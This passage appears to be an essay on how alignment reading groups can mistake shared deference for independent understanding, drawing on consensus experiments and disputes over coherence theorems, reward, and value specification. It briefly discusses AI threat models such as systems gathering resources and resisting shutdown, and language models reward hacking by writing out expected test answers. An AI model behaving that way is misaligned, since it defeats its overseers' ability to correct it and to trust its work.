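If nine of the ten people copied the first, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as if only the first had spoken. A visitor who heard all ten say "sound" couldn't tell which figure applied.

The larger figure assumes that members' errors are independent, meaning that, whether the argument is sound or unsound, one member is no more likely to be wrong when another is. Ten people who read the same essay and overlook the same gap don't meet this condition, even if they never speak to each other. The calculation also assumes that each member judges sound and unsound arguments equally well and is right 70 percent of the time. If the subject misleads people, as Koriat's deceptive questions did, and members are right only 40 percent of the time, ten independent votes for an argument make the odds about 58 to 1 that it is unsound. An alignment group has no answer key from which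 to learn how often its members are right.

Perfect agreement should also make a group a little suspicious. If ten members judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, they will all recognize a sound argument less than 3 percent of the time. When they are unanimous, the argument was probably easier to judge than usual, or they were not independent. A split vote among independent members can be better evidence than a unanimous vote among members who influenced each other. If seven of the ten independent members call an argument sound and three call it unsound, three votes on each side cancel, and the remaining four give odds of about 30 to 1 that the argument is sound.

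Most groups are somewhere between copying and independence. For such cases, statisticians calculate an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where *n* is the number of members and *r* is the correlation between any two members' judgments. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.8. Recruiting more members barely helps, because at that correlation the number never reaches 2, however many join.

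The formula assumes that every member's judgments vary equally and that every pair has the same correlation. It describes how precise the group's average is, so it suits a group that averages ratings from 0 to 10, but it can mislead about unanimous verdicts. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the other nine members copy the first or judge for themselves, which produces a correlation of 0.5. If all ten call the argument sound, the odds that it is sound are only 2.4 to 1, because ten independent people rarely all agree, so the nine probably copied. The formula would count the ten as 1.8 independent judges, and raising 0.7/0.3 to the power of 1.8 would give odds of nearly 5 to 1.

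### What a second opinion adds

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who knows what the guru thinks learns nothing more from a follower's agreement, since the follower would have agreed anyway. The same can be true of a follower who sometimes disagrees. If she is 80 percent likely to agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong, her agreement is still no evidence that he is right. It is evidence only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong.

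A member who got an argument from someone else can therefore add evidence by checking it. Suppose the first member calls an argument sound, and a second member looks for faults in it. She would agree 90 percent of the time if the argument is sound and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. Her agreement multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.9/0.6, raising them from 7:3 to 7:2. If all nine other members check it this way, without relying on one another, and agree, the odds reach about 90:1. So agreement in a reading group can be useful evidence even if all its members started from the same essay, as long as they would have noticed if the essay was wrong.

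Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, proves a more general result. He compares two groups of experts that are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true, and whose individual members are equally likely to accept it. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that everyone accepts the hypothesis by what that probability would be if they were independent. The less dependent group agrees less often overall. Since it agrees just as often on the truth, it must agree less often on falsehoods, so its agreement is a better sign of truth. Dellsén accepts that such agreement may be rarer and take longer to reach. Experts can still discuss their arguments, since an expert who weighs a colleague's reasons instead of taking the colleague's word is judging independently in his sense.

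### Four articles, one source

People can use this only if they notice when others are repeating a single source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would keep improving. A third read one article that said it would and one that said it wouldn't. Another third read four favorable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavorable article. The last third also read four favorable articles and one unfavorable one, but all four favorable articles cited the same expert.

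Compared with one article on each side, four favorable articles with separate experts raised agreement by 15 points, and four with the same expert raised it by 13. The difference of two points could easily be due to chance. People hadn't simply overlooked the names, since they were good at picking out the cited experts from a list afterward. Yousif and colleagues then varied the procedure, with 240 new people each time:

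| What people read | Separate sources | Same source four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, counting only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

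The student essays were meant to rule out one sensible reason for trusting repetition, that journalists check their experts before quoting them. The fourth row is the most striking because half the participants had just said that articles citing separate sources are more believable than articles citing the same one, yet their ratings did not clearly reflect this. The six-point gap in that row was not statistically significant, but with only about 80 people in the comparison, the experiment could have missed a real difference. In the first four rows, the shared source did worse by one to six points, so people may discount repetition a little. They should have discounted it almost entirely, because all four articles repeated the same expert's opinion.

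In the bear experiment, the sources were students who said that a bear was or wasn't on campus. When four articles cited the same student, readers were hardly more convinced than when one did. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know. It is easy to see that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting, but less obvious that four people who found the same essay convincing may have examined its argument only once between them, or not at all.

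### Replies and later experiments

In 2022 Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes suggested, more charitably, that readers may have doubted that the separate economists were independent, since economists often use the same data. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* describes how they tested this. When they told readers that the experts had used different data and methods, agreement among separate experts persuaded people more than repetition of a single expert's view. They found the same with 200 people who read posts about an invented election, in which different pollsters had clearly gathered their own data, and again with 365 more.

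This helps to explain why separate experts were only slightly more persuasive than a single one in the earlier experiments. It doesn't explain why repeating a single expert's claim made it any more persuasive, and people in the new experiments still gave repetition some weight. According to UNSW, repetition may have made the claim more believable by making it familiar, or readers may have assumed that everyone cited the same expert because she was the best.

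The difference between hearing from one expert repeatedly and hearing from several becomes clearer with more repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops, with 132 people in one experiment and 146 in another. After four posts, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts came from one expert or several. After that, it leveled off among people who kept seeing the same expert and continued to rise among people who saw new ones. Even after ten posts from the same expert, people kept whatever confidence they had gained from the first few. The experiments covered only one topic, and the researchers excluded participants who hadn't kept track of the names.

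*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025) reports a study in which 78 American adults each judged 60 claims before and after reading posts about them. Almost everyone moved toward the consensus, and most people did so whether or not the posts shared a source. *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on this research, found that separate sources moved people's beliefs only about two points further on average than a shared one. But 22 percent of participants moved further when the sources were separate, typically by nine points, and 8 percent moved further when the source was shared, by just as much. People who showed either preference in the first session tended to show it again in the second. The difference between separate and shared sources was no larger for claims that were easier to know, which counts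 against Yousif and colleagues' interpretation of the bear experiment.

The 8 percent may have had a point. Alister and colleagues note that if several people each evaluated a source and decided it was worth citing, that is some evidence that the source is good. Whether this applies to a reading group depends on how its members came to read the essay they all cite. If they each picked it from many essays, their choices are some evidence of its quality, but if the organizer put it on the syllabus, only one person chose it.

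The participants in these experiments could all see who had cited whom. Members of an alignment group who say that the Goodhart argument is convincing seldom mention where they got it, so a shared source is harder to notice than it was in the experiments. But they can ask each other, and many already know what the others have read.

### When relying on others is reasonable

A group of people who refused to take anyone's word for anything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is too much to check and most of it takes training to assess. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that somebody else has the evidence. For example, he believed that relativity is correct, though he doubted he had the mathematical ability to follow the case for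 it. Keil similarly wrote that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on one another's understanding.

*Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* (2021) argues that other people hold far more of our knowledge than we realize. This fits Sloman and Rabb's finding that others' understanding can feel like one's own. *Mapping (very) social epistemology* (2026) argues that people who reject a strong scientific consensus are typically being rational, given what the people around them say. A member of a discussion group can therefore have good reasons to trust the group even when it is wrong.

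Hardwig argues that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. In the group whose senior member remembers only that a well-known post covers step 4 of the Goodhart argument, nobody in the chain has the evidence, though each person had a decent reason to trust the next.

The other limit is that expertise is more reliable on some subjects than others. Hardwig thinks an expert's view is more likely to be right than a layperson's when settling a question requires sustained inquiry and that inquiry actually helps to settle it. Questions about what happened in a training run, or whether a proof is correct, meet this condition. It is much less clear that predictions about AI systems nobody has built do, because years of work may make someone better informed about the arguments without making their predictions more accurate. A member therefore has more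 reason to take a researcher's word about what the El-Mhamdi and Hoang model implies than about whether a future system will fit it.

Newcomers also have trouble telling who the experts are. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies in a debate can indicate expertise, since people answer an objection faster when they have already considered it. But he calls such replies problematic indicators, because skilled debaters can be just as quick. This indicator has a serious weakness in an alignment group, because the members all practice answering the same objections. Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence a newcomer can get. Alignment researchers can have track records in experiments and short-term forecasts, but not yet in predicting how systems far more advanced than today's will behave.

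### Why testimony passes on knowledge more easily than understanding

Ten members of a discussion group could all be right about the Goodhart argument because they trusted the same well-informed person, and their agreement would not show that any of them understood it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives the example of someone who knows a physics formula but not why one of its terms is added rather than subtracted.

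The philosopher Alison Hills made this distinction important in ethics with *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). On her view, moral understanding is the ability to give and follow moral explanations and draw moral conclusions. If a trustworthy friend tells someone that an act is wrong, she may come to know that it is wrong, but being told doesn't enable her to explain why or to judge a slightly different act. Hills's account is close to Ylikoski's account of scientific understanding, and it explains why a group can spread a conclusion in one evening but need months to teach its members to defend it.

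The philosophy blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that testimony gives at best knowledge, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) rejects Hills's sharp separation between moral knowledge and moral understanding. It identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience.

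Some of the case against relying on moral testimony doesn't apply to alignment arguments. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* attributes to Hills and others the view that an action has less moral worth if a person does it only because someone told her to. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, also discusses the worry that such reliance damages a person's moral character. But a belief about how reward models fail doesn't need moral worth. The blog post's point still applies, because a member who hears that the short form of the Goodhart argument omits a premise doesn't yet understand the argument, but she now knows to look for the missing premise, which she might not have thought to do alone.

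### When to defer, and how to say so

Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) discusses forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Clarke suspects, but has not measured, that few people who give a date have worked it out themselves, and that people treat each other's dates as independent when most of them come from perhaps ten people. This would make people too sure of their forecasts. As an easy remedy, Clarke suggests that people say, for instance, that they put their own numbers into somebody's model after half an hour's thought, that they are following a named researcher, or that they don't know whom to follow.

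People may not notice that they are deferring. A commenter on Clarke's post warns that someone who hears a forecast with technical reasons attached may feel that the reasons changed her mind, when she used them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The commenter's claim that such reasons are "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence" seems too strong, since people do sometimes follow an argument and find it convincing, and neither Dellsén nor other commenters count that as deferring. But it can be hard for someone to tell whether the argument convinced her or she trusted the speaker. A group member could ask herself whether the same reasons would have convinced her if a stranger had given them.

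Dellsén shows how to combine reliance on others with independent judgment. A doctor who gives a second opinion sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reports what she would conclude from the symptoms and test results alone. She may privately believe something else, because she also knows what her colleague thinks. Members of a group can likewise rate an argument twice, once on their own examination of it and once taking everybody's views into account. The first ratings are the ones to count when judging how much the group's agreement shows. A contributor to *broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly states probabilities that are usually close to the ones they would hold without deferring, "to avoid deference cascades". The contributor adds that, after talking to so many people, it is hard to separate their independent view completely from the one that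 defers to others.

A member may reasonably defer, then, when she has reason to believe that the other person has worked through the argument, when such work helps to answer the question, and when she needs only the conclusion. The conclusion might be enough for deciding which problem to study first, but not for teaching the argument or applying it to a new system. Whenever others might count her view as a separate one, she should say whose it is. If she says that the argument seems sound to her but that she is relying on the senior member for step 4, the others know to count one judgment of that step instead of two. The senior member also learns that someone is relying on her, which gives her a reason to check whether she can still defend that step.

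## Has this happened in alignment discussion?

The group in which everyone relies on someone else for step 4 of the Goodhart argument is invented. To find out how many real groups resemble it, a researcher could repeat Fisher and Keil's procedure in alignment courses and reading groups, with outside judges scoring what members write. Less direct evidence comes from a survey of how familiar AI experts are with alignment terms, and from written disputes in which someone accused others in the field of misunderstanding an argument or never properly stating it.

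### How many experts know the terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, and at most about ten worked on AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied.

Participants rated their familiarity with four safety terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The terms were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation), and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

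| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The rest said they knew a little. Some machine learning topics are obscure too, and 41 percent of the same people had at most heard of Markov random fields, a specialized statistical model.

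These levels of familiarity are easy to confuse. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 percent is the share who said they knew it well or a fair amount. The survey also didn't ask anyone to explain the terms. People who ticked "Know it well" were rating their own understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did before they tried to explain a zipper, so the right-hand column probably overstates how many people could use the terms.

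People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half the participants agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Their agreement doesn't show that they knew the argument, since a person can get the same idea from a movie.

The least familiar participants were also the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and worried people may read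 more about what worries them. The few safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship, could alone account for part of the correlation. Field also had participants read a short text, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of the effect of familiarity, but the result doesn't support Field's explanation.

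Most of these people were outsiders to alignment. In an established reading group, nearly everyone would tick "Know it well" for nearly every term, so the survey would not show who could explain the terms. The written disputes are better evidence, because critics quote what people in the field wrote and those people can reply.

### Theorems that people cited

For about fifteen years, many people in alignment argued roughly as follows. Mathematicians have proved that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a "dominated" strategy, meaning one that is worse than an alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A very capable AI would avoid such strategies. It would therefore maximize expected utility, which means acting as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest average. Writers often concluded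 from this that such an AI would gather resources and resist being shut down.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied the first step. He went through the theorems people had cited and found that none of them implied it. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. That theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Other results are about an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy two of the four axioms, including completeness.

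Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Thornley's example of a violation is a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what he calls a preferential gap.

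The usual argument against such gaps is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose she holds the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between these and the album, so she might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving her a dollar poorer. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as she knows in advance which trades are coming and can reason backward from them.

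Yudkowsky answered in the comments, "Cool, I'll complete it for you then." If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the circle. If it can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle. Thornley replied that the first trick rules out only circular preferences, while the theorem needs a stronger condition, and that the policy blocks the second trick. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which escapes the theorems by having no preferences, and asked for an example of what the agent would actually do. Thornley thought the comparison failed because a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.

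The participants disagreed partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Several commenters used it for any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behavior to some kind of consistency, and by that standard such theorems plainly exist. Thornley answered that these broader theorems are not enough to support the argument. Another commenter said he was attacking a weak version of the argument. The participants also made progress. One devised a trade that exploits an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Thornley called it a "nice point" and explained which agents it would not exploit. He agreed with another commenter that an agent without complete preferences can avoid dominated strategies only under extra assumptions about what it knows and which policy it follows.

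Yudkowsky's position looks more like honest disagreement than shallow understanding, since he could say how he would exploit an agent and why he expected powerful systems to be hard to exploit. Shallow understanding is more plausible among people who repeated the claim. Thornley quotes more than a dozen papers and posts that make it, one of which names two of the theorems and adds that there are "probably others as well". A writer can mistake knowing that a theorem exists for knowing what it proves, just as a group member can mistake knowing that some essay covers step 4 for understanding that step.

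People had openly disputed other parts of the argument for years. About four years before Thornley's post, the researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behavior, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defended a version of the conclusion against him. Both accepted that an agent that departs from expected utility must do worse by its own standards in some situations. A newcomer could reasonably have taken agreement between opponents as strong evidence for that step. But Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who he says overlooked completeness. If he is right, both sides were relying on the same source, so their agreement was a dependent consensus.

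Thornley also thinks the mistake hindered research. He says the researchers who introduced the word "corrigible" failed to design an AI that would let people shut it down because coherence arguments led them to consider only agents with complete preferences. This is his explanation of other people's reasoning, and he offers it in support of his own proposal for such an AI.

### Whether a way of thinking can be written down

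Yudkowsky already had an explanation for why people went wrong about utility. In 2021 he held a series of written dialogues with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and told him that to have the concept as Yudkowsky had it, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One exercise might be to look at choices that supposedly can't fit expected utility and work out how to take money from whoever makes them, a few dozen times over. Yudkowsky had written an essay on the subject, but thought it had failed to teach people because they had done fewer problems than he had. (He later challenged readers to write out the case for AI danger unprompted.)

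A reader of the dialogues wanted Yudkowsky to state the underlying form of his argument and say where his intuitions came from. Otherwise, the reader wrote, Yudkowsky would keep correcting the same mistakes forever, and newcomers would face one more giant hurdle.

Ngo disagreed with much of what Yudkowsky said about AI, but he didn't expect such a statement to help much either. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's greatest regret about his early essays was teaching a theory without working out how people could practice it, and said that reading the essays had done little for people's reasoning about concrete questions. Ngo thought it better to correct researchers' specific mistakes until they had seen enough examples to generalize. The reader replied that scientists have often made progress by reflecting on their own methods, and that others can criticize a method only once somebody has described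 it.

Both positions have some merit. Some skill is tacit, and a good mechanic may be unable to explain how she found a fault, but others can check whether the car runs afterward. Ngo himself noted that alignment researchers rarely get a signal that they are going in the right direction. Without one, a listener will struggle to tell whether "You haven't done the exercises" is a correct diagnosis or a way to dismiss anybody who disagrees.

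The exercise Yudkowsky suggested is better than most in this respect because people can check the result on paper. Thornley did a very similar exercise two years later and described an agent that he could not get to lose money through trades. This gave the two of them a specific case to disagree about, and anyone who had followed it could say which trade they expected the agent to accept. It didn't settle whether advanced AIs will have preferential gaps.

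### Does an AI want its reward?

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by giving it a numerical score, called reward, for what it does. A standard textbook describes this as learning to maximize reward. Many people in alignment inferred from this that a very capable system trained this way would want reward for its own sake and might seize whatever produces it.

Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argued that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The button press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to the action, and those were about trash. The robot may eventually learn what the button does, but nothing so far has strengthened a tendency to seek the button. One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce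 systems that pursue reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Turner said he had been wrong too: "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it." A reader who later reviewed the essay had studied the inner alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of making a trained system's own goals match the ones its developers trained it on. The reader admitted that they could "parrot back" its technical terms but remained confused until they read Turner's essay some months later, when the problem "clicked".

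The reader is describing fluency without understanding, though this is one person's recollection. Unlike Yudkowsky's listener with the bananas, the reader noticed the confusion at the time. But a click is also only a feeling, and the review doesn't show whether the reader could then handle a case Turner hadn't discussed.

Ngo said that he had changed his own mind in a similar way some time before, but that Turner had put the point far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake. When Turner later criticized a slide from a talk by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant that the training process searches for a system that earns high reward, which is compatible with Turner's view that the resulting system need not care about reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about the trained system. "RL maximizes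 reward" can mean either, so a critic can't tell from that sentence alone whether the speaker has made a mistake.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in 2024, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern also disagreed with the essay's substance, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had narrowed the essay by then. In November 2022 he withdrew a description of how reward works that was "not true in general", and in September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to one family of algorithms. Someone who knows only the essay's title has no reason to suspect these limits. A harsher critic complained that readers still came away with "a grossly inflated belief" in the essay.

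Later events suggest that a correction can become a password as easily as the error it replaced. As language models began to cheat on tasks, for example by writing out the answers a test expected instead of writing a working program, people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. Developers call such cheating "reward hacking", which made it sound like a refutation. In December 2025 Turner wrote that he had almost agreed and had drafted a partial retraction. Then he remembered that the essay was about systems whose goal is reward itself, while these systems had found unintended ways to complete tasks. He blamed the confusion on the two meanings of "reward hacking" and took some responsibility as the author.

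If the person who coined a slogan can briefly lose track of what it claims, so can people who met it secondhand. Fisher and Keil's graduates likewise still felt they had understood something after forgetting the details. Unlike someone who only ever knew the phrase, Turner could recover by going back to the argument and working out what it implied for the new case.

In the same text, Turner gave up one of his original arguments. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he stood by his main claims. A reader who compared only his conclusions from the two dates could easily miss this change and the reason for it.

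### What had the argument about human values been?

Agreeing on what people argued in the past can be just as hard. In an early essay, Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie grants the wish in a way that harms her. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, critics pointed out that it usually does what people mean, not just what they literally ask, and said that MIRI's researchers should now find alignment less daunting.

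In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that he had seen Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that the critics had misunderstood, and that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett admitted that his summary of the exchange was a caricature and might be unfair to MIRI.

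Barnett thought both sides had overlooked the problem of specifying human values, which is separate from understanding them or caring about them. Specifying them means producing an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone doesn't provide such a function. Barnett quoted old MIRI texts to show that its researchers had expected specification to be difficult too. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and explained that the instruction left out most of what Mickey cared about. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an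 ordinary person, so part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected.

Barnett knew that people would misread his post, so he opened it by warning that he was not saying MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values. He asked readers to remember that if they remembered only one thing. In the comments, one reader still told another that they had misunderstood Barnett, and someone else contrasted a "strawman Barnett" with the "actual Barnett".

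The old texts support parts of both accounts. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes says that people must build a system to pursue the intended goals, not just to work them out, which is the point MIRI's researchers said they had been making all along. But the same passage also says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible or even impossible, a difficulty Barnett says the researchers later played down. So they seem to have expected both problems to be hard.

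Critics were not the only readers who found the simpler claim in the classic arguments. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel took their examples to suggest that machines would have trouble understanding how to obey human preferences. Garfinkel wondered why they would, since machine learning already handles tasks nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces. Garfinkel had studied the arguments closely, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for this reading. The examples encourage it, because a genie that does something stupid seems not to understand.

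It is less clear that GPT-4 solved the problem MIRI had described. Barnett defines that problem in two ways, as finding a function that an AI could safely optimize and as finding one whose verdicts match those of ordinary people fairly accurately. Goodhart's law is a reason to distinguish the two, because a function might agree with people about nearly every outcome they consider and still fail at the extremes that a powerful optimizer would reach. In the Goodhart argument, GPT-4's good judgment bears on step 1, because it suggests that developers could obtain a much better proxy than they once feared. Steps 3 and 4 concern what happens when a powerful system maximizes that proxy, which answers to ordinary ethical questions don't show. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, and argues that MIRI's essays had not demanded it. Members who could identify this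 as the point of disagreement would understand the debate better than members who only knew which side they were on.

One commenter suggested, partly to make people less defensive, that the whole community, not just MIRI, had changed its mind between roughly 2007 and 2023. That is probably part of the explanation. People who update gradually may not notice, and may then read their present view into what they wrote long ago. Bensinger did acknowledge one change, saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett offered to bet on how well future systems would tell good outcomes from bad, which committed him to a claim others could later check.

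### Complaints from outside

Barnett could compare several old MIRI texts because he knew where to find them and what their terms meant. The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs tend to develop their own language, which skeptics usually don't bother to learn. The skeptics argue that the beliefs are implausible in general and don't address the specific arguments for them. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope repeated this point in March 2023, after Yudkowsky argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

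If Hanson is right, members of a group can hear many objections, find that most miss the point, and conclude that their arguments have survived criticism when hardly anyone has tested the individual steps. This can happen even if the skeptics are diligent, because learning a vocabulary takes time and people can't do it for every alarming theory they come across. Field's finding that experts less familiar with alignment concepts worried less fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if people had stopped reading because they found the arguments weak.

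Pope answered the arguments in their own terms. Yudkowsky had used the human love of ice cream to argue that training produces unexpected desires, since evolution never selected people for wanting ice cream. Pope explained that evolution gave people brains that reward them for eating sugar, salt and fat. When someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward system responds, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. The desire depends on the reward for eating, so Pope's lesson for AI training was to avoid rewarding bad actions, which he conceded might not be easy. Yudkowsky would dispute that this is the relevant lesson. Still, Pope was fluent in the language, could explain how this step of the argument was supposed to work, and put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. A group that treats rejection of its conclusions as a sign of ignorance would misjudge him.

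A later complaint was that outsiders can't find the argument at all. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "no single text" unifies the AI safety community. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and have a stake in the matter because some critics say the company's work will destroy the world. With no standard text to examine, they chose a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that nearly every chapter opened with an allegory or was a story, and that the chapter with the main argument for expecting misaligned AI offered "effectively zero empirical research".

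Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory can accommodate any evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that friendly talk is weak evidence of a model's real drives when chatbots turned out friendlier than expected, but they counted it as a sign of alien drives when a chatbot praised Hitler or encouraged a user's delusions. Barnett and colleagues consider those behaviors all too human. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have always described their views as compatible with new evidence, either because the two reinterpret their past claims or because those claims were vague to begin with.

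People who replied to the essay objected that a logical argument isn't worthless just because no experiments support it, and that some dangerous behavior might appear only in systems more capable than today's. Another reader thought the dispute over "alien" drives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too. This reader wished the essay had strengthened the argument before refuting it.

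Calling a theory unfalsifiable is different from saying that its supporters understand it poorly, because a person can understand a theory that no observation could refute. But if a theory doesn't make predictions, its supporters have fewer chances to find out that they expect different things. Allegories add to the difficulty because anyone can easily retell the story of the genie, the ice cream or the tiny shoes without being able to say which premise it supports.

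The lack of a single text is a weaker complaint, since Thornley found a claim that many writers shared and quoted it from each of them. But Barnett and colleagues give group members a reason for caution. If the case for AI danger exists in many versions, two people who say they accept it, or two who reject it, may have different premises in mind.

### What public disputes leave out

Nobody can estimate from these cases how common shallow understanding is. People usually publish a criticism because they think they have found a mistake, so a collection of disputes will contain plenty of mistakes. Disputes seldom arise over arguments that everyone understands, or over arguments that everyone repeats and nobody has examined. By Thornley's account, people repeated the claim about coherence theorems for more than a decade without examining it.

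The participants are also unusual. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Turner and Barnett have spent years writing out arguments and answering objections. Most members of a reading group have never had to, so they may understand less than these disputes suggest. But people who write for a forum have reasons to sound certain and to choose provocative titles, so public disputes may make them seem more confused about one another's views than they would in person.

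In most of these cases the criticism came from inside the community, which counts in its favor. A fellowship run by the Center for AI Safety supported Thornley's work. On LessWrong's list of posts, *Coherence Arguments*, his essay and the Yudkowsky essay it criticizes each have 158 points from readers' votes. The list also includes a later attempt by John Wentworth and David Lorell to supply a simple coherence theorem. The votes don't show that readers checked the proofs, but a community that rewarded only fluency in its accepted arguments would be unlikely to have voted for a post with that title.

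But corrections don't automatically reach everyone who learned the original claim. Turner added his corrections to the essay itself, where any new reader will see them. Thornley's objection is in a separate post, so a reading group that assigns Yudkowsky's essay may never hear of it unless the organizer adds it.

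## Does asking members to explain reveal the gap?

A group can look for gaps itself by asking a member to explain the argument, without waiting for somebody like Thornley to publish an objection. The wording of the question matters, because most people answer "Why do you think that?" with reasons for their view, and those reasons can leave out how anything works.

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. A supporter might say that polluters should pay for the damage they do, or that many economists like the idea. Those may be good reasons, but a person could give them without knowing what the permits are for. An explanation describes how the system works, step by step. The government issues fewer permits than companies want, so permits have a price. A company that can cut its emissions for less than that price does so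 and sells its spare permits to companies that can't. Emissions fall to the limit, and most of the cuts happen where they cost least. If the speaker leaves out the price, the explanation is missing the reason a company would cut more than it must.

### What explaining does to ratings and attitudes

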